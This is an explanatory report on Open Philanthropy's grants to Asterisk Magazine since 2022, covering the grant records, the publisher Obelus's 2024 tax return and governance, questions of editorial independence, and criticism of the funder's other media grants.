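# Open Philanthropy's funding of Asterisk Magazine since 2022

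## The magazine, its funder and the 2022 launch

Asterisk is a quarterly magazine of long essays, interviews and forecasts on subjects such as science, public health, economics and artificial intelligence. Clara Collier, its editor in chief, announced the project in May 2022, and the magazine first appeared that November. Its publisher is Obelus, a US nonprofit company. Much of the money has come from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Open Philanthropy's three published grants for the magazine, made between January 2022 and May 2024, total about $2.8 million. It has also funded work in several fields that Asterisk covers, including AI safety, so readers have reason to ask how close the two are and what the money was for.

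### The funder

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity that recommends other charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. GiveWell (2017) dates Open Philanthropy's independence to June 2017. Open Philanthropy's staff study causes and recommend grants, and Good Ventures pays for many of them, which is why the grant records use the word "recommended". Tuna and Moskovitz have committed to giving away the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes. By November 2025 the organisation had helped them give more than $4 billion, according to Coefficient Giving (2025).

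Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good. Like effective altruists commonly do, Open Philanthropy compares causes by their importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money they already attract) and tractability (how much more money could achieve). It also funds the movement. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the effective altruism community among the main causes that Tuna and Moskovitz's giving has supported, along with global health, animal causes and AI safety. The Asterisk grants came from Open Philanthropy's Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building programme, which funds people, communities and media concerned with dangers on the scale of a severe pandemic.

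Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) attributes the change to the organisation's growing work with many donors. Donors other than Good Ventures had given over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in the first ten or eleven months of 2025. Each of the old programme areas became a fund that outside donors could join. The mission and the partnership with Good Ventures continued, so Asterisk had the same grantmaker under a new name, though a grant from one of the new funds can now include other donors' money.

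### The announcement and the first issue

Open Philanthropy made its first grant to the magazine in January 2022, to "incubate and launch" it, according to the funder's own record. On 26 May, Collier introduced Asterisk on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, as a magazine of ideas "from in and around Effective Altruism". She wrote that committed effective altruists should find everything in it useful or at least interesting, but that the audience was "the wider penumbra of people who care about improving the world" and who did not routinely read the forum.

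Collier expected most pieces to deal with effective altruism's usual causes, but she cared less about covering particular topics than about showing an "EA-ish" way of thinking. A superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of prediction) might explain the reasoning behind a forecast, or a researcher might discuss a problem in their own work. A writer might also investigate at length something that did not quite make sense to them. She also asked for writing on global catastrophic risks for a wider public, and for historical case studies that help explain the present.

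Collier listed twelve sample questions to give would-be contributors a better idea of her taste. Three concerned biological threats: how to predict the next pandemic, what the biosafety community could learn from the Soviet and American germ-warfare programmes, and how to make effective protective equipment wearable and widely available. Two concerned animals, including whether the typical American cow has a life worth living. Collier also asked why nobody had rolled out oral rehydration therapy, a simple treatment for the effects of diarrhoea, before the 1960s, and why so many people had wrongly expected the repeal of net neutrality to end internet freedom. Only two of the twelve named AI, one about its economic effects over the next five and ten years and the other about what we might learn about it from the evolution of human intelligence. The list suggests that AI was one of several subjects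 in the original plan, and that biosecurity had at least as large a place.

Collier also said she would turn down pure philosophy, "movement evangelism", and articles about effective altruism's own institutions and internal affairs. She said reports on the health of the community could be interesting but lacked the broad appeal she wanted.

Collier would not print recruitment pieces, but in the same post she wrote that she wanted to "show off what this community does best". The plan was for people in or near the movement to write for people outside it, and a magazine that does this well may win the movement support without asking for it. After the first issue came out, one reader ordered copies for their parents and parents-in-law, and described the magazine in the comments as a way to introduce people to ideas close to effective altruism.

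According to other replies beneath the Asterisk announcement, the magazine would appear in print and online. Because it was a popular magazine and not a scientific journal, Collier would choose the pieces herself, consulting colleagues and subject experts where appropriate. One commenter objected to her question about which pathogens besides those usually considered might cause a pandemic, saying that most biosecurity researchers in the movement would not want the topic to circulate widely. Collier answered that she had consulted several people in the field and thought it quite plausible that a writer could discuss natural pandemics without giving ideas to bad actors, though the subject called for caution. She explained the magazine's name with the line "We like footnotes – hence, Asterisk" and said she liked its associations with risk, the stars and pedantry.

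The first issue came out on 21 November 2022, the month the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of effective altruism's largest donors, went bankrupt. *Announcing the first issue of Asterisk* (Collier, 2022) offered it to forum readers as a distraction from "FTXcourse", the constant argument about the scandal. The issue included articles on pandemic prevention, China's semiconductor industry and whether wine is fake, as well as a critical review of *What We Owe the Future*, a prominent effective altruist book.

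### From fiscal sponsorship to Obelus

For at least its first year, Asterisk had no charitable status of its own and worked through a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that accepts donations on a project's behalf and sets them aside for that project. The sponsor pays the bills, employs the staff and keeps the accounts. This lets a new venture take a grant without first setting up a charity, and it makes the sponsor's trustees legally answerable for how the project spends its money.

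Asterisk's sponsor was the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which also runs the movement's conferences and forum. Collier announced that CEA managed the magazine's salaries and benefits, but that the magazine remained an independent organisation and controlled its own editing. The advertisement for a managing editor, the first full-time hire, appeared on CEA's website. In August 2022, CEA's operations team reported that it had begun sponsoring several projects that year, including Asterisk; Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors; and Non-trivial, a programme for teenagers. The team gave its projects financial, legal, administrative and fundraising support, and looked after more than 120 staff across 11 organisations.

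"Centre for Effective Altruism" used to refer to both a legal charity with many projects and one of those projects. In September 2022 EV Ops, the renamed operations team, explained that the umbrella charity had become Effective Ventures to end the confusion, while the project kept the old name. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* (2023) dates the British charity's change of name to 17 August 2022. Its American affiliate, formerly Centre for Effective Altruism USA, became Effective Ventures Foundation USA. Asterisk did not change hands. Open Philanthropy's record of the January 2022 grant lists Effective Ventures Foundation USA as the recipient, but the affiliate very probably still had its old name then, so someone must have updated the entry later.

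Open Philanthropy paid the American charity, but the British one also covered some of the magazine's costs. By 30 June 2023, the British charity had spent £95,118 more on Asterisk than it had received for the project, and its American affiliate later agreed to a grant to clear the deficit. According to the British charity's accounts, most of its own funding came from Open Philanthropy, and its trustees wrote that they worked "very closely with multiple grantmakers" there. In this period, Asterisk therefore depended on Open Philanthropy both directly, through its own grants, and indirectly, through the charity that employed its staff.

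The arrangement ended between the second grant and the third. Open Philanthropy's *Effective Ventures Foundation USA Asterisk 2023* (2023) records an April 2023 grant to the old sponsor, and its *Obelus — Asterisk* (2024) records a May 2024 grant to Obelus. The deficit in the British accounts suggests that the magazine was still with Effective Ventures at the end of June 2023, which would put the move in the following eleven months. A move after June is likely but not certain, because a charity can keep an old fund on its books after a project has left.

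The most likely reason had little to do with Asterisk. In November 2023 the trustees of the British charity decided to turn every project they sponsored into an independent body, which they expected to take one to two years, and then to wind the charity down. Zachary Robinson announced the policy for both the British and American charities that December in *EV updates* (Robinson, 2023). The two had just agreed to pay the FTX bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Robinson wrote that the events of the previous year had made the drawbacks of centralisation "much more salient", and that many of the projects were now well established and would benefit from their own structures.

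Jeff Kaufman, commenting under the post, suggested some possible drawbacks of the projects sharing a legal entity. They ran so independently that they gained little from it, he wrote, and a cautious project had to bear the legal risks of a bolder one unless the bolder one held back. He added that part-time volunteer trustees could not properly oversee so many organisations, each with its own chief executive. Some readers suspected pressure from the Charity Commission, the British regulator, which had opened an inquiry into the charity after FTX collapsed. Rob Gledhill, soon to become the British charity's chief executive, denied that the Commission had encouraged the break-up or that fear of what it might do next had motivated it.

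Robinson named CEA, the careers charity 80,000 Hours and the pledge organisation Giving What We Can among the projects that would leave, and referred to the rest only in general terms. Asterisk may have left under this policy, or it may have been planning to leave anyway. The dates fit the first explanation well but do not rule out the second. Obelus is a registered charity, so the magazine no longer needs a sponsor to receive a grant.

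### From effective altruism to the Bay Area

The editors have also changed how they describe Asterisk. On its *About* page, they now call it "the little magazine of the San Francisco Bay Area" ("little magazine" is an old term for a small literary or intellectual journal). The page does not mention effective altruism. The editors promise to put the Bay Area's "scenes and subcultures" in conversation with themselves and with everyone else, and list as typical pieces a debate on whether AI will lead to economic growth, a personal exploration of Bay Area cults and an agenda for Africa's pro-housing movement.

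Asterisk had begun to drop the older label almost at once. Six months after the announcement, Collier's post on the first issue already called it a journal of "clear writing and clear thinking about things that matter". The *Asterisk Magazine* page on Manifund, a site where small projects raise money, uses the same phrase. It also keeps the 2022 motto nearly word for word, in favour of Bayes' theorem and against "the end of life as we know it", but leaves out the movement. By July 2024 the magazine was also showing a local interest, and its sixth issue focused heavily on California, with pieces on housing policy, earthquake prediction and a planned new city in Solano County.

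Open Philanthropy was slower to drop the old description. In its April 2023 record, it still called Asterisk a journal "focused on topics related to effective altruism, among others". The magazine also kept its ties with its first readers. Collier was still announcing new issues on the EA Forum as late as March 2026, according to the list of posts on the forum's *Asterisk* (2022) page. The Bay Area is also home to Coefficient Giving and a large share of the people who work on AI and its risks, so a magazine about the region's subcultures can still cover much of the same world under a broader label. The new wording shows whom the editors now hope to attract, but not whether the articles have changed.

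Collier edits the magazine with Angela Chen, the managing editor. The publisher is Nadia Asparouhova, who has also written for it. They aim to produce four themed print issues a year, and they run shorter pieces on a blog called Dagger. Recent themes include books and science, and the winter 2027 theme is secrets. Collier's forum posts suggest that it took some time to reach the quarterly schedule, with issues about four months apart up to the sixth and a little under three months apart from then to the thirteenth. Bookstores and newsstands across the United States sell the print edition. Its listed sources of income are donors, subscriptions and a grant from Coefficient Giving.

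## What the grant records and tax return show

Open Philanthropy's records of its three grants for Asterisk are only two or three sentences long each. The amounts add up to $2,802,000.

| Award date | Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Effective Ventures Foundation USA | $730,000 | To "incubate and launch" Asterisk |
| April 2023 | Effective Ventures Foundation USA | $937,231 | To support Asterisk |
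| May 2024 | Obelus | $1,134,769 | To support Asterisk |

Open Philanthropy made the first grant four months before Collier announced the magazine and ten months before the first issue. The second grant came 15 months after the first, when Asterisk had been publishing for about five months, and was 28% larger. The third came 13 months after the second and was 21% larger than the second.

The last two grants may have come from a single decision, although it looks as if Open Philanthropy liked the results and twice decided to give more. Neither amount is a round number, but they add up to exactly $2,072,000. Two unrelated amounts would add up to a whole number of thousands only about once in a thousand times. Perhaps Open Philanthropy approved $2,072,000 in April 2023 to cover more than one year, and the unspent part went to Obelus when the magazine left its old sponsor. Open Philanthropy also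 changed the amount of the third grant in September 2024, four months after the award, possibly as a final adjustment after the old sponsor closed the project's accounts. Neither grant record mentions such a split.

The September change could also have been an ordinary top-up. Open Philanthropy first published a grant of $575,000 for the Tarbell Fellowship, a one-year programme for early-career journalists who want to cover AI and other new technologies. It later raised the figure to $999,000, according to Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good — Operating Costs and Tarbell Fellowship*, a copy of the funder's description. For Asterisk, only the final amount is public. But if the change was a top-up, the round total would be a coincidence, so a single budget seems more likely. If so, the larger third grant is poor evidence that Open Philanthropy had become more enthusiastic about the magazine.

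### The programme label

All three grants came from Open Philanthropy's Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building programme. Open Philanthropy says the programme aims to increase the number of people who try to prevent catastrophes and to help them succeed, with a special focus on biosecurity and advanced AI. The team was formerly called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)". Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a moral priority.

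Good Ventures keeps its own copies of Open Philanthropy's grant descriptions, and the two differ on the first two Asterisk grants. Open Philanthropy places both under work to grow "the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction", while Good Ventures places them under "growing and empowering the EA community". By the third grant, Good Ventures had adopted the new programme name too. Most likely Open Philanthropy rewrote its old pages when it renamed the team, and nobody updated the copies. Good Ventures also still refers to "the EA community" in its description of a grant to the Latecomer Institute for another magazine, where Open Philanthropy does not, so the rewording was not specific to Asterisk.

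The older label is probably closer to what the team had in mind in January 2022. Two months later, the team's head, Claire Zabel, wrote in *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* that the goal was to "grow and support the pool of people" who could work on longtermist projects. She hoped to fund, among other things, more "excellent content" about effective altruism, longtermism and transformative technology, and advertising for good existing work.

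In a footnote, Zabel added that the team sometimes paid for projects without longtermist aims because they were valuable for building the movement, and that its motives for funding them might differ from those of the people doing the work. She did not mention Asterisk, but the description fits it well. Collier did not want "movement evangelism" in the magazine, but the team could still have hoped that good articles about pandemics or economics would bring some readers into the movement.

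Coefficient Giving has kept part of that aim. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes a fund for work outside its AI and biosecurity funds. The fund supports projects that "strengthen the effective altruism movement", among others. Eli Rose, who joined Zabel's team in 2020, now directs the programme.

Asterisk was a small commitment for this team. Zabel reported that the team had committed about $60 million in 2021 and more than $65 million in the first months of 2022. By 2025 the programme had given over $440 million through more than 1,270 grants. Asterisk's three grants made up about 0.6% of that money.

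### Obelus's accounts for 2024

The money mattered far more to the magazine. US charities file a public tax return, Form 990, every year. Siviq, a website that republishes these returns, has the one Obelus filed for 2024. Lucido Data, a similar site, gives rounded revenue and spending figures that match it.

Obelus reported revenue of $1,267,723 for the year. Of this, $1,241,829 (98%) came from contributions, $12,501 (about 1%) from sales of the print magazine, and $13,393 from investment income. Obelus spent $542,823 and ended the year with net assets (what it owned minus what it owed) of $724,900. It had a large surplus because donations exceeded its spending that year, not because the magazine was profitable.

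The May 2024 grant equals 91% of the year's contributions, but the records don't confirm that Open Philanthropy gave that share. The public version of the return withholds donors' names and the amounts they gave, and Open Philanthropy publishes the month of an award but not the date of payment.

The inference is still strong. Obelus had no money on 1 January 2024 and no promised grants outstanding on 31 December, so all the contributions it counted must have arrived during the year. If the Open Philanthropy grant was not among them, other donors gave more than $1.2 million to a charity with two employees, and there is no public sign that they did. Some of the money could have been a transfer from the old sponsor, but much of that would have come from Open Philanthropy originally. Without the grant, Obelus would have had about $133,000 in income, a quarter of its spending.

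Pay and benefits made up 46% of that spending. Collier received $86,177 and Jacob Copeland Eaton, then the managing editor, received $77,953. Writers and illustrators received a total of about $111,000. Obelus also spent $82,853 on advertising, more than six times what it earned from print sales. It describes Asterisk as a free magazine, so the advertising was presumably meant more to find readers than to make money. Zabel had said she wanted to support this sort of spending, though no record connects the grant to the advertising.

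The return covers all of 2024, but Obelus may have run the magazine for only part of the year. Obelus reported no income or spending in its first return, for March to December 2023, which Siviq also reproduces. The old sponsor was probably still paying the bills then and may have continued into 2024, since Obelus began that year with nothing and its only known large grant came in May. Obelus's list of expenses for 2024 also has no separate entry for printing, which would be odd for a print magazine unless someone else paid for some of it or Obelus put the cost under another heading.

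If Obelus took over in May, it spent about $68,000 a month, or $814,000 a year. The old sponsor would have spent close to that, $72,000 a month, if the second grant had lasted exactly until the third. This slightly strengthens the case that the two grants came from one budget, but the comparison depends on guesses about when each organisation was paying.

Some details in the return are unreliable. Obelus reported that two people had received more than $100,000 each, although neither salary it listed was that high. It also put the pay of its officers and key employees at $233,739, about $70,000 more than the two listed salaries combined. No outside accountant had reviewed or audited the accounts. The main totals add up, so the discrepancies may just be mistakes in filling in the form.

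Obelus also changed how it described its work. In the first return, which Collier signed in May 2024, it reported publishing a free magazine "of articles related to artificial intelligence" and the benefits and threats that AI brings. A year later it gave the subjects as policy, science and emerging technology. The first description is weak evidence that the editors intended the magazine to be mainly about AI, because the mission statement in the same return also includes economics, politics, culture and global health.

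Relying on one donor could also cause a legal problem eventually. To avoid the stricter rules for private foundations, a charity like Obelus normally has to show that a large enough share of its support, usually about a third, comes from the public. Most of a very large gift from a single private donor does not count towards that share. New charities are exempt from the test for five years, and Obelus claimed this exemption in its 2024 return. Since its first return was for 2023, the exemption should last through 2027. However, grants that come through another public charity can count in full, and Open Philanthropy's records do not show which legal entity paid Obelus.

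### Funding after 2024

There appears to be no published record of a fourth grant, although Asterisk still listed a grant from Coefficient Giving among its sources of income in December 2026. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Global Catastrophic Risks"* lists ten awards, none of them to Asterisk, but it covers only March to June 2025. Asterisk might have been referring to the 2024 grant, or Coefficient Giving might have made another without publishing it.

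Obelus's savings of $724,900 would have lasted roughly 16 months, until about the end of April 2026, if it kept spending at the rate in its 2024 return. If the 2024 spending covers only eight months of running the magazine, the money would have run out in November 2025. Obelus would have needed about $320,000 to $840,000 in new income to keep going until the end of November 2026.

At the 2024 rate, its other income would have come to about $255,000 over the same 23 months. If costs matched the lower estimate, slightly better sales and donations could have closed the gap without another grant from Coefficient Giving, but at the higher estimate Obelus would have needed a substantial new source of money. The higher estimate seems more realistic, because the old sponsor probably paid some of the bills in 2024 and the magazine has since moved closer to a quarterly schedule. A further grant is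 therefore likely but not certain.

Obelus's return for 2025 would help, since it should show the year's total contributions, though not the donors' names. As of August 2026, the latest year on Lucido Data was still 2024. Charities can extend the filing deadline to November, and new returns often take time to reach public databases.

### Other media projects

The team that funded Asterisk spent much more on Kurzgesagt, a German YouTube channel known for animated science videos. *Kurzgesagt — Video Creation and Translation* records a two-year contract worth $2,649,936. *Kurzgesagt — Short-form Video Content* records another $2,978,000 in March 2022, and Open Philanthropy agreed to a third contract worth about $1.7 million in May 2023. The three total about $7.3 million, more than two and a half times the published total for Asterisk.

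Smaller video producers also received large sums. Should We Studio got $2,320,000 over two years for animations introducing effective altruism, according to Longterm Wiki's *Should We Studio — Video Production*. That award was more than three times as large as Asterisk's first, which was also made in January 2022. Longterm Wiki's *Rational Animations — Video Animation Costs (2024)* records about $1.5 million over two years for another YouTube channel, mainly for videos about AI and its risks.

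Open Philanthropy gave less to other written media projects. The Latecomer Institute received $234,000 to launch an online magazine about humanity's long-term interests, less than a third of what Open Philanthropy gave to launch Asterisk. Even after the increase, the Tarbell grant was smaller than Asterisk's third grant, and it funded a fellowship that trains reporters, whereas Asterisk commissions and publishes articles itself.

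Open Philanthropy wrote in its newsletter that it is an investor in The Argument, a magazine about economic growth and related subjects that began publishing in August 2025. It did not say how much it invested. An investor normally acquires a financial stake in a business, whereas Open Philanthropy gets no share of Asterisk for its grants.

Kurzgesagt's contracts also differ from grants in that a contract normally specifies the work the funder is buying. Open Philanthropy described the third contract as paying for videos on "topics relevant to effective altruism and improving humanity's long-run future". It gave Asterisk money to support the magazine as a whole and did not publish a list of subjects to cover. Obelus reported no donor-restricted funds at the end of 2024. Judging by the public record, Asterisk's editors had more freedom in spending the money, though a grant agreement can include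 conditions that aren't made public.

Open Philanthropy also did not publish why it chose Asterisk, how long each grant should last, how many readers it hoped to reach or what it thought of the results before giving more. It sometimes published a little more about other projects. Longterm Wiki's *Global Priorities Institute — General Support* describes a grant to a research centre at Oxford in more detail, including plans for three research fellows, two operations staff, a larger office, visiting researchers and seminars. For the first Kurzgesagt contract, Open Philanthropy named Zabel as the staff member who investigated it. It also explained that Should We Studio's money came through a call for outreach proposals, but it published nothing about how Asterisk came to apply.

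Zabel's update suggests one reason for so little detail. Her team had begun to spend less time evaluating proposals because it expected most of the projects it wanted to fund to be good enough. She thought she had probably asked grantees for too much information for too long, and worried about favouring projects that could produce impressive numbers. That attitude could benefit a magazine trying to influence a small but important group of readers, since the magazine's effects would be hard to measure. But Zabel was describing a general policy, and Open Philanthropy may have examined Asterisk more closely than its published records show.

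Open Philanthropy also did not publish any plan to stop funding the magazine. According to Longterm Wiki's *Should We Studio — Video Production (2023)*, Open Philanthropy called a later award to Should We Studio an "exit grant", meaning that it expected to end its support for the studio. It did not use that term for any of the Asterisk grants.

Longterm Wiki's *theguardian.org — Journalism on Factory Farming and Animal Cruelty (2020)* records an earlier $900,000 grant for reporting by The Guardian, for which Open Philanthropy publicly committed to having "no editorial control" over what the newspaper published. Open Philanthropy attributed this to The Guardian's own standards for journalism and transparency. The Asterisk records contain no similar commitment, perhaps only because the new magazine had not asked for one.

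## What the statements and governance records show about independence

A funder might have the power to choose or veto what a magazine prints. Even without that power, it might influence editors who don't want to risk losing its next grant. Readers can allow for either possibility only if they know about the funding. The public evidence suggests that Open Philanthropy had no formal control over Asterisk, but it can't show whether dependence on the grants affected the editors. Asterisk now tells readers that Open Philanthropy funds it, but not what share of its funding Open Philanthropy provides.

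### What Asterisk has told readers and donors

In her May 2022 announcement of Asterisk, Collier wrote that the magazine would "retain full editorial oversight". The sentence was about CEA, the magazine's sponsor, so she was ruling out CEA's control. She did not name Open Philanthropy, which had awarded the launch grant four months earlier. When the first issue came out that November, Collier thanked the community but again named no funder, and nobody in the comments asked who was paying. Regular forum readers might have guessed who the funder was, but the wider audience she wanted was less likely to.

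Asterisk was more open in 2025, when it applied on Manifund to raise $70,000 by 21 June to train people to blog about AI. It said in the application that Open Philanthropy had been the main funder of its programmes and still was. The editors wanted other donors, "especially for content related to AI", so that neither they nor the participants would be "too closely associated with any one organization or perspective".

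They described a worry about association, and did not say that Open Philanthropy had ever interfered. But they evidently thought relying on one funder could be a problem, especially on AI, where Open Philanthropy had strong views and made many grants.

On its current site, Asterisk claims "full editorial independence" and promises to disclose its relationship with funders in any stories that mention them. It attributes all views to the contributors, "especially where they contradict each other". Unlike the 2022 statement, the current statement clearly covers the funder, because it comes straight after a sentence naming Coefficient Giving. Asterisk doesn't explain what full independence involves, such as whether the funder's staff see drafts, suggest subjects or discuss past articles when a grant is up for renewal.

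### Who could direct the editors

Open Philanthropy's three records of grants for Asterisk, and Good Ventures' copy of the first, contain no promise about editorial control like the one Open Philanthropy made to The Guardian. Open Philanthropy also made that promise when it gave $300,000 to Prism, a new nonprofit news organisation that worked closely with the political site Daily Kos, to start a criminal justice section. It wrote in its record of that grant that it would have "no editorial control over the content ultimately published" and that all the content would be clearly labelled. Prism was as new as Asterisk, so newness doesn't explain why the Asterisk records lack such a promise.

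The subjects of the grants might explain why Open Philanthropy gave an assurance of editorial independence for Prism and The Guardian but not for Asterisk. Prism and The Guardian received grants to report on criminal justice and factory farming, two causes that Open Philanthropy was already working on, so readers had an obvious reason to suspect it of buying coverage. Asterisk received general support for a magazine on many subjects. Open Philanthropy also wrote more about the Prism grant overall. It named the staff member who had investigated the grant, and Prism's staff reviewed the page before publication. The lack of an assurance for Asterisk is therefore not good evidence that Open Philanthropy kept any control over the magazine. But it means that the only public assurance specifically about Asterisk comes from the magazine itself.

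Obelus's tax return for 2024 is more useful, because filers must answer specific questions about who holds power. According to Siviq's copy, the only voting board member was Collier, who was also chief executive, chief financial officer and secretary. It also shows that no outsider could appoint directors and that nobody outside the board had to approve its decisions. So Open Philanthropy had no vote in the company that year, and no formal way to dismiss or overrule the editor, unless an unpublished grant agreement gave it some say over the work.

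Obelus also reported that it had no independent board members. Form 990 defines independence by a director's ties to the charity, and Collier did not qualify because Obelus paid her a salary. The form doesn't disqualify directors merely for being donors, so a major funder could have sat on the board and counted as independent. Obelus's answer therefore reflects Collier's paid role running the company and is not evidence that she answered to Open Philanthropy.

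The drawback is that Collier had no independent board between her and the funder. Such a board can refuse a grant with unwelcome conditions, or support an editor whose article has upset a donor. The Examination, a nonprofit newsroom, says it won't accept donations that its board considers a conflict of interest or a threat to its independence. At Obelus in 2024, Collier would have had to decide alone whether the money that paid her own salary posed such a problem.

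Obelus had a conflict-of-interest policy but reported that it did not require yearly disclosure of possible conflicts or regularly monitor and enforce the policy. It had no whistleblower policy. It explained that it had not consistently kept written records because it had a small governing body and "made all material decisions informally". This is understandable in such a small, new charity, but if a donor had complained about an article, or the editor had turned down a gift to protect the magazine's independence, there might be no record of it.

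The earlier arrangement did not clearly protect the editor's independence better. The sponsor's trustees could have defended the editor, but the sponsor, a British charity, also relied on Open Philanthropy's money and could have put pressure on the editor itself. The move to Obelus removed both possibilities.

The board may have grown since 2024, and the editor is no longer also the publisher. In a 2025 podcast interview, McKenzie introduced Collier as both, but Asterisk now asks people considering a major gift to write to Nadia Asparouhova, its current publisher. This could keep the editor out of some conversations with donors, though Asterisk doesn't say who deals with Coefficient Giving.

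### Pressure without instructions

Open Philanthropy could have influenced the magazine without a board seat by declining to renew its support, since a grant equal to about nine-tenths of a year's contributions would be hard to replace. Collier told McKenzie that their shared audience had an enormous appetite for dense technical writing but that it was "difficult to monetize". She thought bloggers with a distinctive personal voice did it best, and that a magazine had less of that appeal. An editor in this position might drop an article that criticised the funder, or never commission it, without anyone at the funder asking or knowing.

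The usual remedy is to have several sources of income. An expert witness told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony reproduced by openparliament.ca, that funding certainly affects journalists' independence and that news organisations should not depend on one company, one government or one revenue stream.

Asterisk used the same reasoning in its 2025 application but did not raise enough to change the magazine's position. Manifund lists two donations, of $60,000 and $10,000, both for the blogging programme rather than the magazine. Together they equal 2.5% of Open Philanthropy's published grants for Asterisk.

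The new donors also came from much the same community. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, offered to fund the application in full because he wanted better explanations of AI safety and policy. Austin Chen of Manifund, who gave $10,000, called Asterisk one of the biggest wins in public communication around effective altruism. More donors like these would make the magazine less vulnerable to a decision by Open Philanthropy, but they would do less to reassure an editor worried about offending people concerned with AI risk in general.

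None of this shows that the editors gave in to pressure. Collier planned an "EA-ish" magazine from the start, and Open Philanthropy presumably backed it because it liked the plan. If the two agree about pandemics or AI, they may have agreed before the funding began. Asterisk's statements and the list of Obelus's directors don't show whether such agreement comes from shared views or self-censorship. Even an editor who honestly says she has never received an instruction can't be sure how she would have edited without the grant.

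Documents such as the grant agreements, the correspondence with the funder and records of why the editors rejected pitches would help more, but they are not public. Articles critical of the funder's ideas would be evidence against strong pressure, but they could not show what the editors had left out.

### What readers can find out

One grant probably supplied most of Asterisk's money in 2024, and the magazine's 2025 application called Open Philanthropy its primary funder. The balance may have shifted since 2024, but the current site is less informative than the application. It lists Coefficient Giving beside donors and subscriptions without giving amounts, so readers could easily think the three are similar in size.

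Transformer, a publication about AI run by the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, tells its readers more clearly who funds it. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* states that its primary funder is Coefficient Giving, links to a list of Tarbell's other funders, and says that Transformer retains editorial independence from them.

Asterisk promises disclosure only in stories that mention a funder. An article about AI safety, or about a charity that Coefficient Giving supports, could matter a great deal to the funder without naming it. The promise also doesn't cover contributors who have their own grants from Coefficient Giving. A broader rule would be awkward because Coefficient Giving funds work in so many of the magazine's subjects that a large share of the articles might need a notice, and readers would soon ignore the notices. A simpler improvement would be to state the size of the grants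 on the page that already names the funder.

### Criticism of the funder's media grants

Most of the criticism concerns the Tarbell Center, which pays its Tarbell Fellows to work in established newsrooms. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* counts about $26.0 million in grants to the centre, 89% of it from Coefficient Giving.

Tani (2025) reports in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI complained to NBC News in 2025 about a story on the company's legal threats against nonprofit critics. OpenAI objected to the story's funding rather than its content. The story's author was a Tarbell fellow, and the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story, was a Tarbell donor. NBC added a disclosure after publication.

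Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, replied that there was a strict firewall between Tarbell's funding and the fellows' work, and that Tarbell never directed "coverage, assignments, or angles". People at Bloomberg, NBC and the parent company of The Verge also told Tani that the fellows worked under the newsrooms' own editors. Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's director of communications, said that Coefficient Giving had "no involvement in coverage decisions". She was answering questions about Tarbell, so her statement suggests how the funder sees its role in journalism but does not specifically address Asterisk.

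Tani credited the Tarbell fellows with scoops, some critical of both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. He still thought editors should hesitate before hosting journalists paid by an outside organisation with an ideological point of view. His own outlet, Semafor, had briefly hosted a fellow and ended the agreement without publishing any of the fellow's work. His objection to hosting journalists paid by others applies less directly to Asterisk, which hires its own editors and commissions its own writers.

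The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. Crosson again replied that the fellows and their newsrooms had complete autonomy. The finding is weak evidence of bias, because the Examiner did not compare the fellows with other reporters on the same beat, who also write a lot about safety and regulation.

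The Washington Examiner also reported that The Argument received $1 million from Open Philanthropy in June 2025 for journalism on economic growth and related policies. The newspaper noted that the magazine later ran pieces critical of AI companies, including one arguing for a right to sue them. The report included no response from The Argument. Since the stated purpose of the grant was not AI coverage, the timing is weak evidence of whether it influenced those articles.

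Amuse on X makes a better argument in *The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It*, a partisan newsletter piece that also concerns Tarbell. The piece argues that funders have power through selection because they can pay people who already share their views and then leave them alone. A firewall does not prevent this. In its defence, Tarbell says it chooses fellows for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment".

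Selection almost certainly mattered for Asterisk. Open Philanthropy's movement-building team chose it before it had published anything, and many magazines with different outlooks presumably never got such an offer. This is a good reason to ask which ideas wealthy donors fund, but not to think that Asterisk's editors misrepresent what they believe.

Richard Tofel, who used to run the business side of the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, is wary of judging donors by their politics. In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, Tofel (2026) argues that a newsroom with a list of banned donors will seem unable to cover them fairly, and may seem to endorse everyone else. He still urges caution about OpenAI, which has given American newsrooms $25 million in cash in the last few years. Tarbell is expanding and plans to spend $10 million on AI coverage by the end of 2027, according to Tani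 (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*. Publications that cover AI and want outside money may often have to choose between donors with a stake in the subject.

Published criticism of Asterisk's own funding is hard to find. Neither Tani nor the Washington Examiner mentioned the magazine in their 2025 articles. In *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), Max Harms attacked the arguments in one of Collier's book reviews, not her sources of income. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, which criticized alarmist reporting on AI, even quoted an Asterisk essay in support of its case. Perhaps critics have looked at the magazine and found little to object to, but a small quarterly also attracts much less scrutiny than NBC News.

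## What the magazine published about AI and about its funder's ideas

### The AI issue of June 2023

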